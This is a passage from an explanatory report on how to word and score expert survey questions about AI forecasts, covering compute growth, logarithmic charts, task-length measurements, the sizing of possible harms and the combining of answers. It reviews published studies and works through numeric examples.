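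Researchers should keep a respondent's first answers as well as the revised ones. If most people lower their probabilities to match their dates, or postpone their dates to match their probabilities, that would suggest which format they trust more, though not which is more accurate. Asking about 2046 again in later surveys would also give a series of answers about one fixed date, without curve fitting.

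## How should questions about compute and other fast-growing quantities be asked?

Survey designers should ask how fast a fast-growing quantity will grow and for how long, or when it will pass a threshold, and use software to do the multiplication. People are bad at compounding growth in their heads, even when they know the growth rate. The best evidence for this comes from experiments about epidemics, whose participants were mostly students and online volunteers. People forecasting AI also have to judge whether a trend will continue, and better question wording can't replace that judgment.

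### A small disagreement about the growth rate

Suppose two forecasters agree on how much computation today's largest training run used. One expects that figure to grow 5 times a year and the other expects 4 times. Over five years, the first expects a 3,125-fold rise and the second a 1,024-fold rise, so a modest disagreement about the rate has tripled the answer. Over ten years, their answers differ by a factor of about nine. On a logarithmic scale, the gap grows in proportion to the number of years:

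orders of magnitude gained = years × log10(yearly growth factor)

Disagreement is even harder to see in doubling times. Fivefold annual growth means doubling every 5.2 months and fourfold means doubling every 6 months, which sound like nearly the same forecast. Doubling every 4 months means eightfold annual growth, while doubling every 3 months means sixteenfold. If a respondent gives either an annual growth rate or a doubling time, the survey should show her the other and the total it implies.

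How long growth lasts can matter more than its present rate. If a third forecaster expects compute to grow 5-fold a year for three years and then 2-fold a year for two, her total is 500-fold, less than half of the second forecaster's. Asking only for "the growth rate" would group her with the first forecaster.

### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how much a quantity will rise if it keeps multiplying by the same factor. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested whether wording reduces it. In March 2020, they told 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 cases of a disease. They described the spread either as a daily growth rate or as the equivalent doubling time. They asked for either the number of cases after 30 days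 or the time until the country reached a million cases, and told the students not to use calculators.

| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Students who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
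| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Both changes helped. Doubling times make the arithmetic possible without a calculator. For example, going from 974 to a million takes about ten doublings, and ten times three is thirty. Asking for a time also replaces a huge answer with a small one, which leaves less room for error.

That second advantage is partly an illusion, because errors look smaller in days than in cases. A student who answers 40 days instead of 30 seems to be off by only a third, but growth that slow would produce about 177,000 cases by day 30, nearly six times too few. The median students gave exactly the right number of days, so the choice of unit can't explain their success. Those who saw growth rates may have been lucky, since "a month" is a natural guess for someone who has no idea. When the disease grew by 9% a day and the correct answer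 was 80 days, the median among students who saw growth rates was 90. There, asking for a time reduced the share of students who underestimated growth by only 11 to 13 percentage points, while using doubling times reduced it by about 25.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, analyse the same data further and describe several mathematical models of the bias. One of the simplest shrinks the exponent:

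believed value = starting value × (1 + growth rate)^(b × time)

An accurate person has a b of 1. For the fast epidemic, the median answers imply a b of about 0.39 when students saw growth rates and 0.80 when they saw doubling times. A forecaster with a b of 0.39 would expect training compute that grows 5-fold a year to rise 24-fold in five years instead of 3,125-fold. But 0.39 isn't a sound correction for real forecasts, because b varied even among these students. For the slow epidemic, their median answer with growth rates implies a b of 0.63.

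Warning people that they tend to guess too low is unlikely to be enough. Between 83% and 91% of the students who estimated case numbers thought that most others would guess too low, yet most of the students guessed too low themselves when the epidemic was spreading fast.

AI researchers may do better, since they are used to powers of ten and will have a calculator. For them, convenience is a stronger reason to ask about thresholds than the Swiss results are, because people can easily discuss an answer to "When will a training run first exceed 10^28 FLOP?" Members of the public probably need more help. A survey could ask them for a doubling time, show them what it implies for one, three and five years ahead, and let them revise it.

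### Linear and logarithmic charts

Survey designers often show respondents a chart of past values. On a logarithmic axis, steady exponential growth is a straight line, which should make it easier to extend. Experiments on whether a logarithmic axis helps have had mixed results, largely because they tested different tasks.

In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 Lithuanian students made-up daily case counts for three countries, on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. When asked for the number of cases in Spain on a given day, 86% of students chose the right answer with the linear axis, compared with 42% with the logarithmic one. On the logarithmic axis, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, so the correct choice was 300, but many students read it as 500. Students also did worse with the logarithmic axis when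 asked in which period Spain's cases had risen more (42% correct, against 95%).

The result reversed when students had to predict whether Czech cases were more likely to grow like Spain's or like Finland's. 96% answered correctly with the logarithmic axis, compared with 60% with the linear one. When students had to predict a number, they underestimated it with the linear axis and overestimated it with the logarithmic one.

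Computer science students were at first no better than language students at reading the logarithmic chart. After two slides of explanation, 89% of them read the Spanish value correctly, up from 35%, while the language students improved only from 50% to 58%. No group repeated the questions without the slides, so practice may account for part of the gain. The revised charts also had more labels and gridlines, which may have helped.

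The larger disagreement is about predictions. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. For the two slowest epidemics, people underestimated growth less with a logarithmic axis than with a linear one. For the faster ones, the logarithmic axis improved predictions mainly in comparison with a linear axis that ran up to 10,000 cases, which made the early growth look flat.

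*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite. About 2,000 Americans saw a graph of real COVID-19 deaths up to April 18, 2020, and predicted what the total would be a week later. The regression results imply that 41% of people shown a linear axis gave a prediction within a statistical model's 95% range, compared with 30% of those shown a logarithmic axis. The logarithmic group's predictions were higher.

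A plausible reason is that real growth was slowing. Deaths rose by 39% that week, while cases in the invented epidemics were still growing by more than 20% a day at the end. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that growth will continue at the same rate, so it overshoots when growth slows. A logarithmic chart of training compute may likewise encourage people to extend the line without asking who will pay for the computers. A linear chart isn't much better, because the same data would look almost flat until the last year or two.

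Ryan and Evers, in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, also concluded that logarithmic axes made people's predictions of coronavirus cases less accurate. The logarithmic axis raised the average error by about 14,000 cases in a study of 266 online workers who saw real data from four countries, and by about 900 in a study of 403 who saw a made-up outbreak. However, the preregistered analysis found no significant difference in either study. Ryan and Evers argue that this analysis had less statistical power and included obvious outliers, which is reasonable, but an effect that depends on the analysis deserves less confidence. They also measured errors by subtraction, which favours low guesses, and about three-quarters of predictions were too low whichever axis people saw. According to the preprint, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, education reduced the effects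 of the axis but did not eliminate them.

Changing the chart can improve forecasts. *An extended logarithmic visualization improves forecasting accuracy for exponentially growing numbers* (Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka, 2025) tested a logarithmic chart with the vertical axis on the right and the horizontal axis extended to cover the forecast period. People made better forecasts with it than with ordinary linear or logarithmic charts. They still had trouble with values midway between two labelled marks, and adding smaller marks didn't help. Eye tracking suggested that they looked at the smaller marks but couldn't convert a position into a number.

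Another approach gives each order of magnitude the same height but spaces the values within it evenly. *Lost in Magnitudes* (Batziakoudi, Rey and colleagues, 2025) compared two such designs with a linear chart, a logarithmic chart and an older design. The 132 participants read invented budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The linear chart was the least accurate for most tasks. The logarithmic chart was about as good as the new designs for reading a single value but worse for judging how many times larger one value was than another. *Beyond Log Scales* (2025) defends similar charts by arguing that people picture large numbers on a segmented line, as many of Landy's participants did.

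### Reading a chart and answering on a scale

The 42% result doesn't mean that most people would enter wrong answers on a logarithmic slider, because reading a logarithmic chart is a different task. Chart readers have to work out the number from a position. With a slider, the software shows the number for each position, and respondents move the handle until the number matches their belief.

If the slider displayed no number, respondents could misplace their answers by reading the scale as evenly spaced between labels. Suppose a respondent believes the answer is 500 and assumes that 500 is halfway between 100 and 1,000. She will put the handle at the midpoint, which is actually 316 and too low by only a fifth of an order of magnitude. When every power of ten has a label, this mistake never changes an answer by more than a factor of about 1.9. If the scale has labels only at 10^27 and 10^30,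 the same mistake places 5 × 10^29 FLOP at about 3 × 10^28, which is 16 times too low. Scales for compute should therefore label every order of magnitude and print the chosen value.

Batziakoudi and colleagues avoided sliders altogether. Participants typed a number from 1 to 999, picked thousands, millions or billions from a menu, and saw the result in words and digits. Everyone used this box, so the experiment can't show whether it beats other formats, but it would be easy to adapt. For FLOP, the respondent could type 3 in one field and 27 in another, and the screen would show "3 × 10^27 FLOP" next to the size of a familiar training run. (As with any reference value, that one could pull her answer towards it.)

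### From a compute requirement to a date

The compute a particular system will need is harder to estimate than the compute developers will use, because it has no trend to extend. In Cotra's "biological anchors" report, the medians for different hypotheses ran from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP.

Her estimates assumed 2020 algorithms, and any similar question needs to specify which year's algorithms to assume. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from fewer operations. If that efficiency tripled every year, for example, a system that needed 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would need only about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. Two experts who agreed about the technology could then give answers almost three orders of magnitude apart, because one assumed 2020 algorithms and the other assumed today's. Forecasters often use "effective compute", which counts gains in algorithmic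 efficiency as extra computation, but the survey question still needs a baseline year for algorithms.

Converting a requirement into a date changes how wide the uncertainty looks. The respondent in the earlier example had a median of 10^29 FLOP for the AI surgeon and a 95% point of 10^32. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^27 FLOP and compute grows 5 times a year. Developers would reach her median in just under three years and her 95% point in a little over seven, so the three orders of magnitude between them correspond to about four years.

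But the conversion depends heavily on continued growth. If compute grows fivefold a year for three years and then doubles annually, the 95% point is nearly 13 years away. An expert on brains or learning algorithms may have no special knowledge of chip factories and budgets, so it makes sense to ask different people about the requirement and the growth. Asking one person for a date combines the two estimates, so nobody can tell which one caused a later disagreement.

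Forecasters now have evidence that Cotra didn't have in 2020. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. The AI Futures Project's original model used these measurements to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model used task lengths to set the effective compute such a system would require. This replaces speculation about evolution with a measured trend, but someone still has to judge how long a task an AI system must manage before a company would rather lose its programmers than the AI. That judgement could easily be off by an order of magnitude.

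### Estimating the factors separately

Decomposition means breaking a quantity into factors, estimating each one and multiplying the estimates. For example, each of Cotra's neural-network estimates was a product of three factors. The method is attractive because experts may know something about each factor even if they have no feeling for the total.

Errors in the factors also multiply, so in orders of magnitude they add. If s1, s2 and s3 are the standard deviations of the three factors' log errors, and r is the correlation between each pair, the standard deviation of the product is:

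s = √(s1² + s2² + s3² + 2r(s1s2 + s1s3 + s2s3))

Suppose each factor is uncertain by one order of magnitude. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and s is √3, or about 1.7 orders, because an error in one factor often offsets an error in another. If the errors are fully correlated, r is 1 and s is 3 orders. If r is 0.5, s is about 2.4 orders.

The correlation greatly affects the mean. The mean of a lognormal distribution is about 2,800 times the median when s is √3, and more than 20 billion times the median when s is 3. Analysts who multiply three correlated ranges as if they were independent can therefore get the median right but the expected value wrong by many orders of magnitude.

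When one person estimates every factor, her errors are likely to be correlated. If she thinks surgery is harder than it looks, she will probably raise her figures for both the size of the system and the experience it needs. Giving the factors to different specialists should weaken the correlation, unless they all rely on the same published estimate. A shared tendency to guess low doesn't cancel when the factors are multiplied. If people underestimate each of three factors by half, the product is an eighth of the true value.

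Whether decomposition helps depends on how well people could have guessed the total directly. Multiplying three independent factors, each uncertain by one order of magnitude, is better than a direct guess that is uncertain by three orders but worse than one that is uncertain by one. Decomposition would probably hurt estimates of the compute used in next year's largest training run. A well-informed researcher who knows this year's figure might get within a factor of two or three by extending the trend. She could instead multiply the number of chips, their speed, the fraction of that speed developers achieve and the length of the run. But if each is uncertain by a factor of two, the product is uncertain by a factor of four, even with independent errors. Decomposition is more likely to help with the AI surgeon question, because nobody has a trend to extend.

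Designers should ask for the median of each factor, since the medians of lognormal quantities multiply to give the median of the product, whether or not the quantities are correlated. Multiplying the ends of the ranges, however, gives too wide a range if the factors are independent. If each of the three factors has a 90% range that extends 1.6 orders of magnitude either side of its median, multiplying the lower ends together and the upper ends together gives a range that extends 4.9 orders either way, but the correct 90% range extends only 2.8. Asking for the total directly before showing the product is also worthwhile. If the two differ greatly, the respondent can see that she has misjudged something, though not which part.

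### Forecasts of task length

Most estimates of what a future system will need can't be checked soon. The length of tasks AI systems can complete is a better test, because it grows quickly and METR publishes measurements of it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI systems with professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model with a two-hour time horizon at 50% reliability succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. METR suggests imagining a new hire or freelancer with little context, because someone who already knows the project would often be faster. If a survey question leaves out how much context the worker has, experts may picture different workers.

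It also has to state the reliability. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the two commonly quoted horizons are related as follows:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β measures how sharply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6. An expert who confuses the 50% and 80% horizons can be wrong by nearly an order of magnitude from that confusion alone.

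In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from a baseline of 1.5 hours. In May, with more than seven months of the year left, one model reached 3.1 hours, and the forecast was less than 10% above that. METR published another measurement in June but described it as not robust, and there doesn't seem to be a later one. The forecast looks too low, but it hasn't been scored yet.

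What growth rate did the experts have in mind? *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, puts growth at about 3 times a year before 2024 and about 10 times a year since. Counting eight and a half months from mid-April to the end of December, a baseline of 1.5 hours would become 3.3 hours at the old rate and 7.7 at the new one. The median forecast is almost exactly what the old rate gives. (This assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, which holds if β stays the same.)

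Exponential growth bias could produce such a forecast, but so could a considered belief that progress would slow. The forum post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Experienced forecasters have also been surprised. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a Planned Obsolescence post by someone who works at METR, called forecasts made in mid-January "much too conservative" only a month later. One post proves little, since people whose forecasts are on track have less reason to write about them.

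A survey could distinguish the two explanations by asking for both the growth rate and the value. If an expert says that the horizon doubles every four months and will keep doing so, her answer for December should be about 6.5 hours. If she says 3.4, she has made an arithmetic error, which the software can flag. If she says the horizon will now double every seven months, 3.4 hours is consistent with her beliefs, and only the measurements can show whether she is right.

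The measurements can change too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the estimates for existing models shifted somewhat. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, twice the gap between the May reading and the median forecast. The question should therefore specify which version of the measure will settle it. It should also specify what happens if AI becomes too capable for the test to measure, since METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. For a longer forecast, the survey could ask when the 80% horizon will first pass 8 hours, and let respondents answer that METR will have stopped measuring it before then.

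## How should the size of possible harm be asked about?

Surveys should ask for the chance that harm will exceed each of several sizes, such as 100, 10,000 and a million deaths, instead of asking for one number. Harm is harder to estimate than dates or compute because it can be zero, whereas every training run uses some compute. The average harm also depends mostly on rare, enormous outcomes, and there are few precedents. Participants in the typhoon experiment could study past losses, but forecasters have no such list of AI disasters.

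### When the answer may be zero

A logarithmic scale has no zero, so an analyst can't place an answer of "no deaths" on it. She could replace zeros with a small number, but the result would depend on the number she picked. Suppose nine members of a panel expect no deaths from an AI system and the tenth expects 1,000. If the analyst replaces each zero with 1, the geometric mean is about 2 deaths. If she uses 0.01, it is about 0.03.

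The usual remedy is to ask first whether there will be any deaths, and then how many there will be if there are any. The answers combine like this:

chance of more than x deaths = chance of any deaths × chance of more than x if there are any

Suppose a forecaster is estimating how many people the deadliest AI-assisted cyberattack of the next ten years will kill. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it will kill anyone and, if it does, a one-in-three chance that it will kill more than 100, so the overall chance of more than 100 deaths is 10%. Her median is about 30 deaths if anyone dies, but zero overall. A report needs more than one of these medians, because the 30 leaves out the 70% chance that nobody dies and the zero doesn't show that she sees any risk of deaths.

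"Any deaths" also needs a definition. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies on the way to another hospital, forecasters may disagree about whether the attack killed him. Starting at ten deaths instead of one would make such disputes matter less.

Zeros are also a problem in questions about ratios. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI could increase losses from cyberattacks. It points out that some attacks, such as those by amateurs on a uranium-processing plant, don't happen today. The number of attackers then starts at zero, and no multiple of zero can describe an increase, so someone has to estimate the new number directly.

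### One forecast in three designs

The table below gives the forecaster's full beliefs about the deadliest attack. The last column shows how much each range adds to her mean, assuming she spreads her probability evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range and rules out more than 100 million deaths.

| Deaths | Her probability | Deaths added to her mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0 |
| 1 to 100 | 20% | about 4 |
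| 100 to 10,000 | 8% | about 170 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 1.8% | about 3,900 |
| 1 million to 100 million | 0.2% | about 43,000 |

Her mean is about 47,000 deaths, and more than 90% of it comes from an outcome she gives a 1-in-500 chance. If she instead ruled out more than 10 million deaths, the mean would fall to about 12,000.

The simplest design asks for a single estimate of deaths. For example, one respondent could honestly answer 0, 30 or 47,000, depending on whether she gives her median, her median assuming at least one person dies, or her mean.

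A second design is to ask for the chance that harm exceeds each of several thresholds. She answers 30% for any deaths, 10% for more than 100, 2% for more than 10,000 and 0.2% for more than a million. A reader can see the tail directly from these answers. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding some amount of harm rather than the expected amount.

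The drawback is that her mean now depends on one very small probability. If she enters 1% for more than a million deaths because it looks small enough, her mean rises to over 200,000. The 1-in-X answers about extinction suggest that changing the format could shift such a probability much further than that.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes fixing the probabilities and letting forecasters choose the death tolls. A forecaster asked for the tolls with a 50%, 25%, 1% and 0.1% chance of being exceeded might answer zero, 3, about 130,000 and 10 million. The designer doesn't have to choose thresholds, but the method works only if the forecaster can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

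The third design offers ordered categories, such as "minor", "significant" and "catastrophic". The UK's National Risk Register does this for the reasonable worst case of each hazard. Our forecaster might consider either 10,000 or a million deaths a reasonable worst case, and the category wouldn't show how likely she thought it was. Categories are useful for sorting a long list of risks quickly, but their averages can mislead. Suppose each category stands for 100 times as much harm as the one before. If half of a panel picks category 1 and half picks category 5, the average is category 3. But the average harm is about half that of category 5, or about 5,000 times that of category 3.

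Thresholds are therefore the best of the three designs for estimating expected harm. Categories can still help decide which risks deserve the longer questions.

### Deaths or survivors

For the largest disasters, it matters whether a scale counts deaths or survivors. A disaster that kills 99% of eight billion people causes 7.92 billion deaths, and one that kills all but 5,000 causes only 1% more. But the first leaves 80 million survivors, 16,000 times as many as the second.

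The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left. The distance between the two definitions depends on the scale:

| Outcome | Log of deaths | Log of survivors | Log of (deaths / survivors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million people die | 6.00 | 9.90 | −3.90 |
| 10% of people die | 8.90 | 9.86 | −0.95 |
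| 99% of people die | 9.90 | 7.90 | +2.00 |
| All but 5,000 people die | 9.90 | 3.70 | +6.20 |

Catastrophe and extinction differ by one order of magnitude in deaths but by more than six in survivors. A reader who commented on the post by Forecasting Research Institute and Morris guessed that many forecasters, when asked about extinction, really estimate the chance of losing 99% to 99.99% of people. He thought a loss of 99.99994%, which would leave 5,000 survivors, was much less likely. He suggested also asking about survival rates in between, such as 10%, 1% and so on down to one in ten million.

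These extra questions would show whether forecasters see a difference, but outcomes with very different numbers of survivors can still be about equally likely. A pandemic might kill 99% of people and miss remote islands, whereas an AI system that deliberately hunted people down might not stop at 99%. Someone who worries mainly about such a system could reasonably give similar probabilities to 99% of people dying and to everyone dying.

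A count of survivors is useless for smaller disasters because it barely changes between a thousand deaths and a million. The log-odds of the share of people who die, shown in the last column of the table, work for both smaller disasters and near-extinction. But few people would find a log-odds slider easy to use, so it is probably better to ask for the number of deaths in accidents and the number of survivors in near-extinction.

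Switching from deaths to survivors can also change people's answers. In one experiment, 158 people judged how deadly 20 health problems were, using four wordings that should have led to the same death rates. Some people learned that 80 million Americans had had influenza and estimated how many had died. Their typical answer implied the correct rate of 6 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others learned that 5,000 people die of influenza in a normal year and estimated how many catch it and survive. Their typical answer implied 511 deaths per 100,000 cases. The four wordings gave similar rankings of the 20 problems, so the wording mainly affected the size of the estimated death rates.

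### What people believe about causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked students how many people in the United States died each year from each of 41 causes. They told one group that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were close to the truth. After the researchers excluded four people with extreme answers, the groups had 39 and 31 members. These were some of the typical estimates (geometric means):

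| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate, given 50,000 road deaths | Estimate, given 1,000 electrocutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the first group's estimates for the two differed by a factor of only 68, and the second group's by 244. The group given the higher reference value gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. That value was 50 times the other group's, but the two groups' estimates for the causes in the table differed by factors of only 1.2 to 4.3.

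The study also shows that a true value of zero is hard to analyse. Smallpox had killed nobody in the country since 1949, but the two groups' typical estimates were 88 and 37 deaths. Lichtenstein and colleagues had to leave smallpox out of every analysis that used ratios or logarithms, so their summary of the students' errors omits a cause of death that both groups overestimated.

In another experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters said which of two causes killed more people and how many times more. The answer sheet had a logarithmic scale printed at the top, marked from 1 to 1,000,000, to suggest what kinds of numbers to use. The median student was off by a factor of 22.5 and the median League member by a factor of 17.6. The scale may have helped, but there was no group without it for comparison, and it clearly didn't make up for people's lack of knowledge.

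Some errors depended more on the cause of death than on how many people it killed. People tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and floods, and to underestimate deaths from quiet ones, such as diabetes. The local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. Pachur (2024) re-examines the 1978 study in *The perception of dramatic risks*, whose subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", attributes the errors to the coverage. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained the likely causes of the errors to a new group and asked them to avoid such errors, but the group's answers were no better.

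AI forecasters also learn about most accidents from the news, so they may overestimate the kinds that get the most coverage. But the students' pattern doesn't show that forecasters underestimate large AI disasters. We'd expect that pattern if uncertain people move their estimates towards a typical figure, and nobody knows whether the true toll of an AI disaster is above or below the figure forecasters think of as typical.

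### Scope insensitivity

Scope insensitivity means responding too little to the size or extent of what a question describes. For example, a person who gives a deadly AI-assisted attack a 2% chance in each year should give it about an 18% chance over ten years. If she says 3%, she has mostly ignored the longer period. Karger and colleagues mention a similar inconsistency about place, where people give a war anywhere a lower chance than their forecasts for separate regions imply. They recommend checking forecasts for such contradictions, especially when nobody can yet tell how accurate the forecasts are.

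But similar answers to different questions can be reasonable. Suppose one group gives a 4% chance that an engineered virus will kill more than 1,000 people, and another gives a 3% chance that it will kill more than a million. These answers make sense if a virus that kills a thousand people would usually go on to spread around the world. Each group also saw only one threshold, so neither could compare the two.

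Showing everyone both thresholds makes the comparison explicit, but people may then give different answers just because they think they are supposed to. A survey could show one threshold to a random half of its respondents and both to the other half. If the two halves gave similar answers for the same threshold, we could be more confident that the answers reflected beliefs about the virus.

The term also applies to how people value harm. Someone might offer the same donation to prevent a thousand deaths as to prevent a million, perhaps out of thoughtlessness, but perhaps because they have reached the limit of their budget or want to support a cause without putting a price on each life. Neither of the last two reasons can justify an estimate of how many people will die, because the outcome can show that the estimate was wrong.

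Surveys should therefore separate estimates of an outcome's size and probability from judgments of how bad it would be. A person may think that extinction would be vastly worse than losing 99% of humanity, because it would end all future generations. That is a reason to spend more on preventing extinction, but not to give it a higher probability. Karger and colleagues discuss the view that scoring should punish forecasters more for underestimating existential risks than for overestimating them. They would rather give policymakers unbiased forecasts and let the policymakers decide how much worse one kind of error is. "Catastrophic" is also a poor category label without a number beside it, because people may report how bad an outcome would be instead of how large.

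### Reading a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. The categories often rise by a constant ratio. In the UK's National Risk Register, each likelihood category is five times as likely as the one before, but the 2017 edition labelled them with evenly spaced numbers, 1 to 5.

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested several matrix designs on 1,426 people in the UK and then on another 1,273. Participants answered 18 questions that required understanding the uneven steps between levels, such as which of two flood risks had fallen more. Suppose one risk drops from level 5 to level 4 and another from level 3 to level 1. The second moves further on the grid, but if the lowest level counts as 1 and each level is five times the one below, the first drops from 625 to 125 and the second only from 25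 to 1.

In the first experiment, people who read a paragraph of text got 7.2 questions right on average. People who saw an ordinary matrix got 7.6, which was not significantly more. Making the cells larger towards the high end raised the average to 7.75, which was significantly better than text, but the gain was very small.

In the second experiment, changing the labels helped much more. People who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 7.6 for those who saw 1 to 5. The researchers had told both groups that each level was five times the last, so those who saw 1 to 5 either forgot this or couldn't apply it. The new labels also helped on questions whose answers people couldn't read off the axis. They made basic reading very slightly worse, perhaps because they were unfamiliar. Moving the explanation of each level from a separate key onto the axes had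 no clear effect overall.

Even with the better labels, people got more than 40% of the questions wrong. Most of them weren't used to such charts, but experts have trouble too. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for linear graphs.

Labels from 1 to 5 also encourage people to multiply the levels when they should add them. Multiplying gives a score of 5 to a risk at level 5 for likelihood and level 1 for impact, and a score of 9 to a risk at level 3 for both. If both scales rise fivefold with each level, the two risks have the same expected harm, since 625 × 1 equals 25 × 25. Adding the levels gives both risks a score of 6, because the levels work like logarithms, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers.

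These experiments tested how people read risks that someone else had placed on the grid, so they don't show that the new labels would improve an expert's own ratings. But if experts are rating AI harms in categories, there is little reason to use labels that hide the steps between categories. Printing the number of deaths in each category would be clearer still. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge, however, that numerical labels can make a rough judgement look precise.

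### Asking about AI-assisted cyberattacks

According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), AI-enabled cyberattacks are among the most developed areas of quantitative AI risk modelling. Even there, evidence from human experts is limited. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Those nine assessed one of the project's nine scenarios, in which criminals use ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Most of the project's core team work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk.

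The model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The experts estimated what each factor would be if criminals had an AI system that could solve a particular test task. They did this for several tasks of increasing difficulty. Each time, they answered a four-step question, giving the low end of a range, the high end, a best guess and their confidence in the range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, adopts this question to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

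The people giving estimates disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be because a probability can't exceed 1. A fairer test would compare the spread of the quantities in logarithms with the spread of the probabilities in log-odds.

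The exercise seems to have confused some experts. One apparently ignored the figure for attacks without AI and gave a value a third as large. Another gave the same estimate for every task linked to one of the factors, however difficult the task was.

The researchers also asked a language model to play five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the increase in total risk implied by its answers was sometimes less than a tenth of that implied by the human experts' answers. A model can therefore agree closely with people on probabilities but still disagree with them about the size of the harm.

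The tail depends partly on how the researchers turned these answers into curves. They treated the best guess as the peak and, for quantities, fitted a curve with a fixed lower and upper end. Its mean is:

mean = (lower end + 4 × peak + upper end) / 6

Suppose the fitted curve for the damage from one attack runs from $100,000 to $1 billion and peaks at $1 million. The mean is about $167 million, almost exactly a sixth of the upper end. Raising the upper end tenfold would raise the mean nearly tenfold, even if the best guess stayed at $1 million. The curve also gives no probability to damage above its upper end. Murray and colleagues recognise that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare disasters account for much of the expected harm, and they recommend modelling it separately. They also advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

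In its questions about major AI risks, the Forecasting Research Institute fixes the size of the harm and asks forecasters for its probability. This avoids fitting a curve to the damage, but anyone who wants to estimate expected deaths needs answers for several thresholds between 50 deaths and 10% of humanity. Either 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage meets the lower threshold, so a forecaster's answer doesn't show which she expects.

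The institute's question about reported cybercrime losses asks for dollar amounts instead, and the answers are close together because there are years of records. Records for the factors in a ransomware model are much poorer, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Studies like SaferAI's could also ask experts directly about the total, such as the chance that yearly losses in the scenario will exceed $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion. If an expert's answers didn't match the total implied by her own four factors, she could reconsider both before anyone used either.

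## How should the answers be combined and scored?

Analysts can undo the benefits of a good question format by combining the answers badly. If they average raw numbers that span many orders of magnitude, the highest answer determines the result. If they average logarithms, an answer close to zero can have almost as much influence. They should choose a method based on what the combined figure is for, before they see any answers.

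### Three estimates of deaths

Suppose three experts estimate the deaths from an AI disaster at 10^2, 10^4 and 10^9. The arithmetic mean is about 3 × 10^8. The geometric mean comes from averaging the exponents, which gives (2 + 4 + 9) / 3 = 5, or 10^5 deaths. The median is 10^4. The table also shows what happens when one expert changes her mind.

| Method | Original answers | Highest answer falls to 10^8 | Lowest answer falls to 1 |
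|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 333 million | 33 million | 333 million |
| Geometric mean | 100,000 | 46,000 | 22,000 |
| Median | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

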